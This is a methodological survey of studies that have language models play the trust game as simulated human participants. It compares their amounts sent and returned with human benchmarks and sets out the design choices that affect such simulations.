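# Using language models as simulated participants to reproduce human trust game results

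## The trust game and the human results to be matched

The trust game, or investment game, is an economic experiment for two players who do not know each other. The first player, the trustor, receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to send to the second player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. Economists use the amount sent to measure trust and the share returned to measure trustworthiness. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the game, and more than 20,000 people have played it in laboratories since. Researchers have recently had language models play it too, to see whether their choices match those people make.

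A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher has prompted to decide as a person would in an experiment. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote a prompt that gives the model $10, pairs it with an unknown player online, explains the tripling and ends with the question "How much money would you give to the other player?" Some researchers add a persona, a description of the person the model is to play, as in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025). Others use models in both roles. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) cast the model as an "Investor" with $100 or as a "Banker" who holds $150 and must decide how much to give back. The answers to many such prompts form a silicon sample, a set of simulated participants that the researcher treats as if it were a sample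 of people. Other researchers have models play the game to study the models themselves. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) told their models to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk, to see how they would behave as economic agents.

The idea of a silicon sample comes from *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 the background details of real respondents to American surveys and compared its answers with theirs. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), John Horton reran classic economics experiments on GPT-3 and recommended simulation as a way to pilot a study before paying people to take part. This is appealing for the trust game, which is expensive to run with people. In *The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies*, Jiang, Lunawat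 and Shapiro (2015) needed twenty people and several rooms for every session of nine pairs, and each person received at least $10. Johnson and Mislin report in *Cultures of Kindness* that some experimenters save money by doubling the money instead of tripling it, giving the trustee no starting sum, or paying only a few players drawn by lot. A model answers within seconds and costs very little, so a researcher can try a dozen wordings in an afternoon.

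### The rules and the selfish prediction

In the original version both players start with $10. Call the amount sent *x* and the amount returned *y*. The players then finish with:

- trustor: 10 − *x* + *y*
- trustee: 10 + 3*x* − *y*

Suppose the trustor sends $5. The experimenter triples it, so the trustee receives $15 on top of the original $10. The trustee returns $7. The trustor ends with $12 and the trustee with $18, so both gain. The trustor sent half the endowment. The return ratio, meaning the amount returned divided by the multiplied amount received, is 7/15, or 0.47.

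Together the players finish with 20 + 2*x* dollars, so each dollar sent adds two to the total, which reaches $40 if the trustor sends everything. Whether the trustor gains from sending money depends only on the return ratio. With tripling, the trustor breaks even at a ratio of one third and loses money below it. With doubling, the break-even ratio rises to one half, which is one reason to check the multiplier before comparing return ratios across versions of the game.

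Purely selfish players never reach the larger total. Economists derive this prediction by working backwards from the last move. A selfish trustee keeps everything, because returning money would reduce their own payoff and the two players will not meet again. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing, so both keep their original $10. These strategies form the unique subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing their own decision at any stage.

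The prediction that the trustor sends nothing assumes both that the trustor is selfish and that the trustor believes the trustee is selfish. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a trustor who cares only about money but thinks the trustee may not be selfish has a reason to send some. Sending money is therefore not proof of kindness. It is also not a pure measure of trust, because some people would give money away even if they could get nothing back. Experimenters isolate this motive with a companion task, the dictator game.

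### The original experiment

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran the game once with each of 32 pairs of undergraduates at the University of Minnesota. Under their "double-blind" procedure, neither the other player nor the experimenter could connect a decision with the person who made it. This removed the ordinary reasons for behaving well towards a stranger, such as reputation, contracts and fear of punishment.

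The selfish prediction failed badly for the trustors. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, gives the number of trustors who chose each amount:

| Amount sent | $0 | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Thirty of the 32 sent something, and the mean across all 32 was $5.16. The standard deviation was $2.94, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean is roughly $4.10 to $6.20. Simulated means of $4.50 and $6.00 would both be compatible with the experiment.

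The trustees did not behave as the theory predicts either, but their choices were more divided. On average they received $15.48 and returned $4.66, a return ratio of about 0.30, so the average trustor lost $0.50. (EconPort's summary gives the average return as $4.56 at one point, evidently a slip, since it also reports the $0.50 loss.) Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that many later experimenters also found that trustors lost a little money on average.

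The average combines two quite different kinds of trustee. Of the 28 who received more than $3, twelve gave back nothing or $1. EconPort counts twelve who returned more than the trustor had sent, while *Reciprocal Motives* counts eleven. Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20, so both of these popular amounts earned an average profit, though a very small one at $10.

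Berg and her colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs and showed them a summary of what the first 32 had done. The mean amount sent hardly changed, at $5.36, but the mean amount returned rose to $6.46, so trustors gained $1.10 on average instead of losing $0.50. Half of the trustors sent either $5 or $10, up from about a third.

This second result has not replicated consistently. Jiang and colleagues repeated both conditions in Montreal in 2007 and at Irvine, California, in 2015, then ran three more sessions at each site, showing participants a summary of the previous session each time. In Montreal, the mean amount sent was $4.67 without a history and rose to $7.00 by the fifth session. At Irvine, the amounts sent fell after participants were first shown a history. With nine pairs per session, neither change from the first session to the second was statistically significant. Researchers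 who want a model to reproduce the effect of social history therefore first need to decide which human result it should match.

### The 2011 meta-analysis

A single experiment with 32 pairs is a weak basis for a benchmark, so most researchers use Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011), which pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the finding, people typically send about half of their endowment. The mean return ratio is 0.372, with a published standard deviation of 0.114. At that ratio, a trustor in a game that triples the amount sent comes close to breaking even, gaining about 12 cents on each dollar sent.

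The benchmark covers only games in which the trustor can choose how much to send. For the earlier working paper, Johnson and Mislin excluded experiments in which the trustor could only send a fixed sum or nothing, because such a choice cannot show degrees of trust. Their averages therefore don't show what people do in that version. They calculate the return ratio by dividing the average amount returned in a study by the average amount available to return, so trustees who received a lot count for more than they would in an average of individual ratios. A simulation has to use the same formula, or its ratio may differ from the human one only because it was calculated differently.

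Several features of the protocol go with higher or lower figures. The highlights published with *Trust games* give the directions:

- Trustors send less when payment is random, that is, when only some players, drawn by lot, receive what they earned.
- Trustors send less to a simulated counterpart, which here means a computer or a confederate of the experimenter in the trustee's place.
- Trustees return less when the multiplier is lower, when they play both roles and when they are students.

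The double-blind procedure that Berg and her colleagues used made no significant difference. People in Africa send less than people in North America. Another meta-analysis, *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness*, found that men send slightly more than women.

These comparisons are between studies whose protocols were not randomly assigned, so a laboratory that pays by lottery may also differ in other ways from one that pays everybody. The list of features that affect sending also changed as the data grew. In the working paper, with 84 replications, Johnson and Mislin found that trustors sent a smaller share when the stakes were higher and when the trustee also had a starting sum, and they found no significant effect of a simulated counterpart. The 2011 abstract lists the simulated counterpart and random payment as features that affect sending, but does not mention stakes or the trustee's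 starting sum. Random payment lowered the amount sent in both versions, so it is one of the safer findings.

In the working paper, though, protocol accounts for about 40% of the variance between studies in the share sent and about 30% of the variance in the return ratio. The human average therefore depends on the rules of the game. If a prompt gives the trustee no starting sum, or doubles the money sent, the simulation should be compared with human data from a game with those same rules.

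### Two spreads that are easy to confuse

The standard deviation of 0.114 most likely measures variation between studies rather than between individual trustees. It therefore probably doesn't show that most trustees returned between a quarter and a half of what they received.

Johnson and Mislin state in the working paper that they had no data on individual players and that each observation is the average of a whole replication. The share sent has a mean of 0.509 and a standard deviation of 0.138 across 84 such averages, and the return ratio has a mean of 0.365 and a standard deviation of 0.094 across 75. The 2011 paper enlarges the same collection of replications, and its return ratio has a similar mean (0.372) and standard deviation (0.114). Nothing suggests that Johnson and Mislin switched to data on individual players for that paper.

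Individual choices vary more than twice as much as study averages. The amounts sent by the 32 trustors in the original experiment have a standard deviation of $2.94 on an endowment of $10, or 0.29 as a share, compared with 0.138 for study averages. This is expected, because averaging cancels most of the differences between people. A typical replication in the working paper had about 140 players, so perhaps 70 trustors. With an individual standard deviation of 0.29, chance alone would give the averages of such groups a standard deviation of only about 0.035. The actual figure is four times as large, and the rest reflects real differences between studies in rules, places and kinds of people.

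The original experiment suggests the same for trustees, although its published summaries do not include a standard deviation for individual return ratios. Twelve of the 28 trustees returned almost nothing. In a hypothetical but plausible case where those twelve returned exactly zero and the other sixteen returned exactly half, the standard deviation would be 0.25.

If a researcher takes 0.114 as the spread among individual trustees and finds the same figure in a silicon sample, the simulated trustees resemble one another much more than real trustees do, and the comparison hides this. The study-level figure is useful for judging whether the average of a simulated experiment falls within the range of averages from human experiments. In the working paper, study averages for the share sent run from 9% to 89%, so landing inside that range is only weak evidence that the simulation matches human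 behaviour.

### Individual choices and where to find them

Individual choices are needed to judge the spread and shape of the distribution, and the table from the original experiment is the simplest source. The choices form a broad hump around the middle, with eleven of the 32 trustors sending $5 or $6, and a separate peak at $10, where five people sent everything they had. Only two sent nothing, the amount that selfish theory predicts. The rest are scattered over nearly every amount in between. Real trustors favoured sending half or all of their money, but most did neither.

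Jiang and colleagues measure this scatter with entropy, which captures how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is zero when all trustors send the same amount and would reach 3.46 bits if they spread evenly over the eleven whole-dollar options. It is 3.14 bits for the original 32 trustors, close to the maximum, and 2.88 bits for the 28 who saw the social history. Entropy complements the standard deviation, because a sample split between $0 and $10 has a very large standard deviation even though it contains only two different answers.

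With only 32 trustors, the size of each cluster is uncertain. Five of them sent $10, which is 16% of the sample, but the true share could easily be half or twice that. Larger sets of individual choices exist, though each uses its own rules. Jiang and colleagues tabulate results for all 90 of their pairs, 72 of which had seen a history. *Preferences of adolescents* describes a data set in which young people in Hungary divided 1,000 forints in steps of 100. *The determinants of trust* draws on large representative samples from six OECD countries, and *Ethnic diversity, poverty and social trust in Germany* uses data from a German household panel whose members played with €10 and a multiplier of two.

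In the Hungarian and six-country datasets, everyone played both roles, and trustees answered by the "strategy method", stating in advance how much they would return for every amount they might receive. This gives a full schedule of responses from each person, which is easy to compare with a model's because a researcher can ask the model the same questions. But playing both roles is one of the features associated with lower returns in the meta-analysis, so the human benchmark is probably too low for a model that has played only the trustee.

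The studies also measure trustworthiness differently. The six-country study includes the trustee's own starting sum in the denominator. A trustee who receives $15, already holds $10 and returns $5 has a return ratio of 0.33 by the definition used here and 0.20 by that study's. The Hungarian study averages the percentage each person returns over all the hypothetical amounts, regardless of how often real trustors send them. Both measures are acceptable, but a researcher who compares a published mean from one of these papers with a simulated return ratio may find a gap caused only by the difference in formulas, or miss a real one. It is safer to calculate the human and simulated figures from individual choices with the same formula.

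## Setting up the simulated experiment

After choosing which human results to match, a researcher has to choose a model, write the prompt, and decide how to sample answers and handle unusable ones. Each choice can change the amounts sent. Xie and colleagues published most of their choices in detail, so their design is the main example here. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Amogh Mannekote and colleagues made nearly opposite choices for the same game.

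| Choice | Xie and colleagues | Mannekote and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, older GPT models, Llama 2, Vicuna | Llama 3.1 (two sizes), Gemma 2 |
| Personas | 53, written by GPT-4 | 50, from an existing collection, with random personality traits added |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.05 |
| Answer | beliefs, desires and intentions, then an amount | a whole number of dollars |
| Partner in repeated games | the same model with another persona | a fixed strategy |

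### The model and its version

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the same instructions for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it and leaves both with nothing. Human proposers in the experiment they copied offered 19% of the sum on average. The models' average offers ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1. Models from the same company also differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 38%, far more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4 offered 23%, about half as much as GPT-5.1.

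Opus 4.1, at 20%, came closest to the human average. The averages were spread so widely that one of the ten could easily have come that close by chance. A researcher who picks the best match from a list should therefore check it against human data that wasn't used to pick it.

The exact model version matters too. OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4, distinguished by date. Xie and colleagues give dates for two of their GPT-3.5 models but not for GPT-4, on which their main conclusions rest, so their most important results are hard to repeat exactly. Mannekote and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that anyone can download and keep.

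Some models are too weak for the task. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early simulation of the ultimatum game, the smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate.

### Wording, order and language

The safest prompt changes the human instructions as little as possible. Xie and colleagues leave out the trustee's own $10, which may lead trustors to send more. Apart from the rule about returning money, their trust game and dictator game prompts differ only in that the trust game prompt describes the model as paired "online" with the other player. The word probably matters little, but the difference was easy to avoid.

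Small changes to the prompt sometimes matter, but telling a model to imitate people doesn't reliably make its offers more human. Polachek and colleagues added one sentence with this instruction, although their prompt already asked for an answer "as if you are human". Offers rose in seven of the ten models. Three of those seven had been offering far less than people, so their offers moved in the right direction, but two had already been offering far more and moved further away.

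The order in which simulated participants play games can affect their choices more than the feature under study. In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) had three models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. Each model simulated 400 participants, who each played for small, medium and large stakes in one of four orders. All three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, regardless of the stakes. The researchers could have mistaken this for an effect of the stakes if they had used only one order. Rewording the instructions without changing the payoffs altered GPT-3.5's choices considerably, but those of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 only slightly.

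The same problem could arise in the trust game if a model plays both roles in one conversation, or states one by one how much it would return for each amount it could receive. A researcher can start a new conversation for each question or randomise the order of the questions.

The answer format also affects the models' answers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four models on five decisions from games such as the dictator game, comparing an open question with a list of 21 options. The average answer changed significantly in 11 of the 20 comparisons. They recommend open questions unless the task requires a list. For a replication, it makes sense to offer the choices that the human participants had. If a list is necessary, it is also worth checking whether the order of the options affects the answers. Polachek and colleagues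 cite work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka on models' sensitivity to the order of multiple-choice options.

There is less evidence on which language to use for prompts. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, wrote all their prompts in English because models perform worse in other languages. That is a good reason if the aim is correct answers, but a model prompted in English may not give the best imitation of, say, Hungarian adolescents dividing forints. Kitadai and colleagues did not test this, so a researcher working with such data should try prompts in both English and the participants' language.

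### Personas

The simplest option is to give the model no persona. Wang and colleagues recommend this unless the research question concerns particular groups, because personas change results in ways that are hard to predict. They tried 14 personas, such as a male decision maker or a mathematician, and found a statistically significant change in 100 of 280 comparisons. Occupations changed the answers more often (48%) than sex, age, education and ethnicity did (26%). Some of these changes may be small, because even a tiny shift is significant if a model gives almost the same answer every time.

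The main argument for using personas is that, without them, the model's answers can be too uniform to represent a group of people. In the dictator game, GPT-4o without a persona gave away exactly half of the money in all 100 runs.

A short demographic persona makes sense when the human participants have something in common. Brookins and DeBacker, whose study Wang and colleagues review, told their model to be an undergraduate because they were comparing it with undergraduates. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025), Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino report that their personas brought simulated choices in the ultimatum game closer to human ones, mainly for the player who accepts or rejects the offer.

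Xie and colleagues used longer descriptions. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas from a template with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. The five printed examples are a software engineer, a chef, a paediatrician, a police officer and a fashion designer, all between 25 and 40. All five are admirable. For example, the chef is "outgoing and warm", the paediatrician is compassionate, and the police officer has a strong sense of justice. If the other 48 are similar, the descriptions themselves may encourage generosity. The personas also don't represent any particular population, and certainly not the Minnesota undergraduates who played the original game.

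Mannekote and colleagues started from GenAgents, an existing collection of personas with details such as income, education and political views. They added randomly drawn scores for five personality traits, including openness and conscientiousness. Random scores suited their study of how traits relate to choices. But real traits and circumstances do not combine at random, so the average of such a sample is not an estimate for any real group.

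Adding detail to a persona does not guarantee a better imitation. Wang and colleagues point out that much of what models learn about a group comes from text by outsiders, so a persona may reproduce outsiders' descriptions of the group. They also cite a case in which adding either a male or a female persona shifted the answers in the same direction.

### Acting or predicting

A researcher can ask the model to play the game itself or to predict what a certain kind of person would do. Prediction takes fewer queries, since a single question can yield both an average and a standard deviation. Playing the game produces individual choices, which are easier to compare with human ones.

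A model's predictions of how groups of people will play often disagree with how it plays as members of those groups. Mannekote and colleagues asked each model how much people with different characteristics would send, then had the same model play 50 personas. For each characteristic, they ranked the groups by predicted and by simulated amounts and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across nine characteristics, the median correlation was 0.83 for Gemma 2, 0.50 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and 0 for the smaller one. These are rough measures, since a characteristic with only two groups, such as citizenship, can only have a correlation of 1 or −1.

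The models' predictions also differed from their simulated choices in how much a characteristic matters. In all three models, the predicted and simulated shares of the variation in amounts sent that openness explained differed by about 0.55, more than half of the total variation. These results show that a prediction cannot replace running the game, but not which method is closer to human behavior, because Mannekote and colleagues did not compare either one with human choices.

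*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach et al., 2025) compared the trust that models stated on a psychological scale with how much money they invested in a partner and how easily that partner persuaded them. Stated trust had little correlation with the other measures, or even a strongly negative one. The models were playing themselves rather than people, but a researcher who wants to know how much a simulated participant would send should still ask for an amount instead of relying on a questionnaire.

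### Temperature and repeated draws

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one. Temperature changes these probabilities before the draw. If *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* it becomes

*p*(*a*)^(1/*T*) ÷ the sum of *p*(*b*)^(1/*T*) over all possible answers *b*.

Suppose a model answers with a single number and, at temperature 1, says $5 with a probability of 60%, $7 with 30% and $10 with 10%. The same model then behaves as follows:

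| Temperature | $5 | $7 | $10 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0% | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | $5.50 | $1.04 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | $6.10 | $1.58 |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | $6.63 | $1.87 |

A low temperature removes nearly all the variation between repeated answers. In this example it also lowers the mean, because the most likely answer is below the average.

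Mannekote and colleagues chose 0.05 so that others could replicate their results. At that setting a persona gives nearly the same answer each time, so almost all the remaining spread comes from differences between personas. Xie and colleagues chose 1 to make the decisions more diverse. Their spread has two sources, which add up as variances:

total variance = variance of the personas' average answers + average variance within a persona.

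If the personas' averages have a standard deviation of $1.00 and repeated answers from one persona have a standard deviation of $1.50, the whole sample has a standard deviation of about $1.80. Xie and colleagues count each persona once, which is the closest parallel to a human experiment in which each person decides once. However, one answer per persona cannot separate the variation between personas from the variation within each persona, whereas ten answers from each would.

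Polachek and colleagues drew 150 answers in each condition without personas in their 2026 experiments. The spread within each condition therefore comes entirely from chance variation in the model's answers to a single prompt. Drawing more answers would give a more precise estimate of the model's average but would not add different kinds of people.

A high temperature does not guarantee that a model's answers will vary as much as people's do. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 1 and found that the standard deviation of its answers averaged 0.054 of the range of possible answers, compared with 0.231 for people. Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues ran GPT-4 as the proposer in the ultimatum game 1,000 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 2. With a plain prompt, almost every run proposed an equal split, whatever the temperature. This is possible because, under the formula, an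 answer with a probability of 99.9% against a single alternative at temperature 1 still has about 97% at temperature 2. GPT-3.5's offers were less concentrated, and they came closer to the human distribution as the temperature rose to 1.5, then moved away again at 2.

Researchers have not settled on a standard temperature. Of the twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three set the temperature of GPT models to 0 and five set it to 1. Wang and colleagues recommend the provider's default, but this was 1 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, so two researchers who both used the default may have used very different temperatures.

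### Reasoning before answering

Xie and colleagues had their models write out beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount to send. One GPT-4 persona wrote that it believed in the goodness of humanity and sent $10. Another, an analyst, noted that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. This method lets a researcher check whether the amount fits the stated reasons. Writing the reasons first may also change the amount, because human trustors do not usually have to write about their beliefs before they decide.

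Xie and colleagues tested whether further reasoning mattered by adding "you must think step by step" to the persona. GPT-4's average rose by only $0.02. But the models were already writing out their reasons, so this result is weak evidence that they would have given the same answers if asked for only a number.

Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues found a larger effect in the ultimatum game. Human proposers most often offered 50 of the 100 coins, as did GPT-4 with a plain prompt. When the prompt included ten real human decisions, GPT-4 mostly offered 50 or 40. When each example also came with a reason, the peak at 50 disappeared and 40 became the most common offer at most temperatures. The researchers conclude that stronger reasoning moves the results towards economic theory and away from human behaviour, though 40 is still far more than the near-zero offer the theory predicts from a selfish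 player. It is less certain that stronger reasoning caused the shift, because the researchers wrote the reasons themselves and the model may have copied their content. A match with the human data is also less impressive when the prompt includes examples from those data.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games and found that the reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to enforce social norms. In the 2026 experiments by Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, offered 4% on average and often worked out how little it could offer without being rejected. Because models differ in more than reasoning, the cleanest test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Anyone simulating the trust game should run this test, since a model that reasons its way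 to the selfish strategy would send nothing.

### Real or fixed partners

In a single-round game, a simulated trustor doesn't need a partner, because it chooses how much to send before the trustee acts. A simulated trustee needs an amount to respond to, and using the amounts that human trustors sent prevents errors in simulated sending from affecting the comparison of simulated and human returns.

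Repeated games require more thought about how the trustee will respond. Xie and colleagues formed 16 pairs, using the same model but different personas for the trustor and trustee. After each round, the prompt reported what both players had done and gave the trustor a new $10. This lets the players respond to each other, as people do, but an overly generous trustee will also affect what the trustor does next. Mannekote and colleagues instead gave the trustee a set of fixed strategies, so trustors who face the same strategy can be compared fairly. The drawback is that the trustee may not respond as a person would.

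One shortcut is to have a single model write both players' moves. *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) compared this with using two separate GPT-4 agents, neither of which could see the other's personality, over five rounds of the ultimatum game. The separate agents matched human play significantly better. More than 90% of the single model's errors came from its strategies rather than from mistakes in carrying out the game.

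### Invalid answers

Xie and colleagues report a valid response rate, the percentage of personas that send no more than the $10 available. The rate was high for most of their models, but not for the smallest Llama 2 model. Wang and colleagues also count refusals and answers in the wrong format as invalid. Most researchers discard invalid answers and keep sampling until they have enough valid ones, but only four of the twelve studies in the review report how many answers were invalid.

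The number of lost answers matters because the losses may not be random. In the 2026 experiments, Polachek and colleagues kept only 1,220 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,500 ultimatum game answers. At the largest stake, 226 of 300 answers were usable for the ultimatum game, compared with 297 of 300 for the dictator game. This was the only stake at which the model offered less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The missing answers may have nothing to do with this reversal, but the comparison deserves caution because about a quarter of the ultimatum game answers at that stake are missing.

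A model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. For example, a trustor who sends $7 has stayed within the limit but may have missed that the amount sent is tripled. In early trials for *Homo-Silicus*, the models got the payoffs wrong, so Polachek and colleagues added the correct payoffs to the prompt. Asking the model a few questions about the rules before it makes its decision would catch such errors.

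### What to disclose

Other researchers can repeat a simulation only if its authors publish:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs and whether reasoning was on
- every prompt in full, including hidden instructions, in the original language
- all personas, how the researchers made them and which population they represent
- the temperature as a number, along with any other sampling settings and the random seed
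- the number of personas and the number of answers from each
- the order of questions and options, and which questions shared a conversation
- the partner's model or strategy, and what the prompt said about the partner
- the definition of an invalid answer, the number in each condition and what happened to them
- the raw answers and the code that turned them into amounts
- any other prompts or settings the researchers tried before choosing these

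## Comparing average amounts sent and returned

The simplest way to check a silicon sample is to compare its average with the human average. Trustors and trustees need separate checks, because a model can send about as much as people do and still return far more or far less.

### Trustors in a single round

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's 53 personas sent an average of $6.9 out of $10. This was more than the human average of $5.97, which appears to come from James Cox's *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (2004). They also tested other models, all from 2023 or earlier. Vicuna-7b sent the most and GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, most of whose personas sent less than the human average, sent the least. Xie and colleagues still conclude that GPT-4 simulates human trust well, mainly because it reacted to changes in the game much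 as people did.

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, compared language models' choices in both roles with human data. They typed their prompts into the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players start with 12 points. The trustor can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which are tripled before the trustee receives them. The trustee can then return any part of their total, including their own 12 points.

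Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 single-round games for each model and persona. Each query had the model play against itself 30 times, so these games come from only about 20 separate queries, and games within a query may have influenced one another. The human data come from an earlier experiment on the effects of testosterone, in which 82 women made 492 single-round decisions.

The table shows the average share sent or returned. Some entries are calculated from the percentage gaps between models and people that Ou and colleagues report. For the repeated game, which lasted six rounds, the table shows the first round.

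| | People | Bard | ChatGPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, no persona | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Sent, selfish | 49% | 49% | 23% | 20% |
| Sent, unselfish | 66% | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Returned, no persona | 17% | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| Returned, selfish | 18% | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| Returned, unselfish | 20% | 37% | 50% | 38% |
| Sent, repeated game, no persona | about 65% | about 50% | about 50% | over 60% |
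| Returned, repeated game, no persona | 34% | 17% | 51% | 21% |

Without a persona, all three models sent about half, and none differed significantly from people. But Claude sent significantly more than the other two, by 8% to 12%, so at least one model must have missed the human average by a few points. A moderate gap is hard to detect because the human choices varied twice as much as each model's.

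The personas were instructions to play as a selfish or an unselfish person. Ou and colleagues compared them with two groups of the women, divided by how much they gave away in a dictator game. Those who gave less than 5 of 50 units counted as selfish, and those who gave 15 or more counted as unselfish. Bard's trustors matched both groups in the amount they sent. ChatGPT-4 and Claude showed a larger difference between selfish and unselfish trustors than the women did, perhaps because an instruction to be selfish affects behavior more than a tendency to give little.

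In the neutral condition, ChatGPT-4 sent about 50% on average, well below the median of 70% sent by Xie and colleagues' GPT-4 personas. Their median is close to what ChatGPT-4 sent when playing an unselfish person. This fits the suspicion that their admirable personas encouraged generosity, although the prompts and probably the model versions also differed.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports trust game results for two newer models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 nano. The billion agents in the title belong to a separate simulation of how opinions spread. For the trust game, the researchers gave the models personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Their cleaned data set has 96,125 respondents, and each persona they used made one decision as trustor. GPT-4.1 nano generally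 sent less than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even with identical personas.

Guan and colleagues plot these averages without human figures beside them, so the plot doesn't show which model is closer to people. The averages became more stable as the number of simulated trustors grew, but a larger sample doesn't remove any bias in the model. Their prompt also includes a sample answer of $5, which may have pulled the amounts towards half.

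### Trustees in a single round

Without a persona, all three of Ou and colleagues' models returned more than the human participants, who were women. The models returned between 23% and 32% of the points they held, and the women returned 17%.

These shares look low because the total includes the trustee's own 12 points. They can be roughly converted to the return ratio used here. If the trustor sends 6 points on average, the trustee receives 18 and holds 30. Human trustees returned 17% of their total, which would be 5.1 points, a return ratio of about 0.28. The same calculation gives about 0.38 for Claude, 0.45 for Bard and 0.53 for ChatGPT-4. On these figures, the human trustors lost almost a point on average, while ChatGPT-4's trustors gained more than three.

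Personas affected the models' returns much more than the human results justify. Selfish and unselfish women returned almost the same share (18% and 20%), but switching from a selfish to an unselfish persona raised Claude's share from 0% to 38% and ChatGPT-4's from 7% to 50%. Across all the games, Ou and colleagues found that changing the persona altered the results 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model.

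Guan and colleagues asked each persona how much it would return for each of ten amounts received. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, trustors made a profit at most of these amounts, so the return ratio was usually above one third. Guan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the simulated trustees follow norms of reciprocity. A simpler possible explanation is that the model is partly copying the sample answer in the prompt, which returns $8 out of $15 with the explanation that this lets both players profit.

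*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) compared 20 models with a human return ratio of 0.372. The main method repeatedly shows a model several past transactions and asks what fraction the trustee will return, with earlier answers shaping later questions. This measures what the model expects of trustees. The researchers ran separate single-round games to measure what the models return themselves. The standard deviation they used for the human data, 0.114, most likely describes variation between studies rather than between individual trustees.

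### Several rounds with the same partner

People send and return more when they expect to meet again. In the first round of Ou and colleagues' repeated game, the women sent about 65%, compared with 50% in the single-round game, and returned 34%, compared with 17%. Claude was the only model that sent as much as the women did. ChatGPT-4 returned more than the women, while Bard and Claude returned much less, although both had been more generous than people in the single-round game.

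The models differed from humans even more clearly in how they reacted to the other player. When a trustee returned 10 percentage points more, human trustors sent about 14 points more in the next round. ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely reacted, and Claude sent about 2 points less. When a trustor sent 10 points more, human trustees raised the share they returned by about 3 points, compared with 1 point for Claude and less for the other two. Claude's tendency to exchange more in a repeated game disappeared in a variant where a die roll could end the game early.

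Xie and colleagues are more positive about repeated play. The trustee usually returned more than the trustor had sent, as human trustees do, in 14 of their 16 GPT-4 pairs and 10 of their 16 GPT-3.5 pairs. But this test is easy to pass because the money triples, so any return of more than a third of the tripled amount counts as a match.

Li and colleagues tested trustors only, in ten-round games against a program that returned nothing, half or all of the tripled amount every time. They report earnings as a fraction of the maximum possible, from which the average amount sent can be worked out. If the program returns half, a trustor who sends *x* dollars finishes the round with 10 + 0.5*x*, and the most anyone can earn is $15. A model that earned 90% of the maximum therefore finished with $13.50 per round and sent $7. For the program that returned half, this gives:

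| Model | Told to be helpful | Told to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $4.9 | $4.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $5.5 | $4.9 |
| o1-mini | $6.7 | $0.1 |
| o3-mini | $9.4 | $0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $9.1 | $7.0 |

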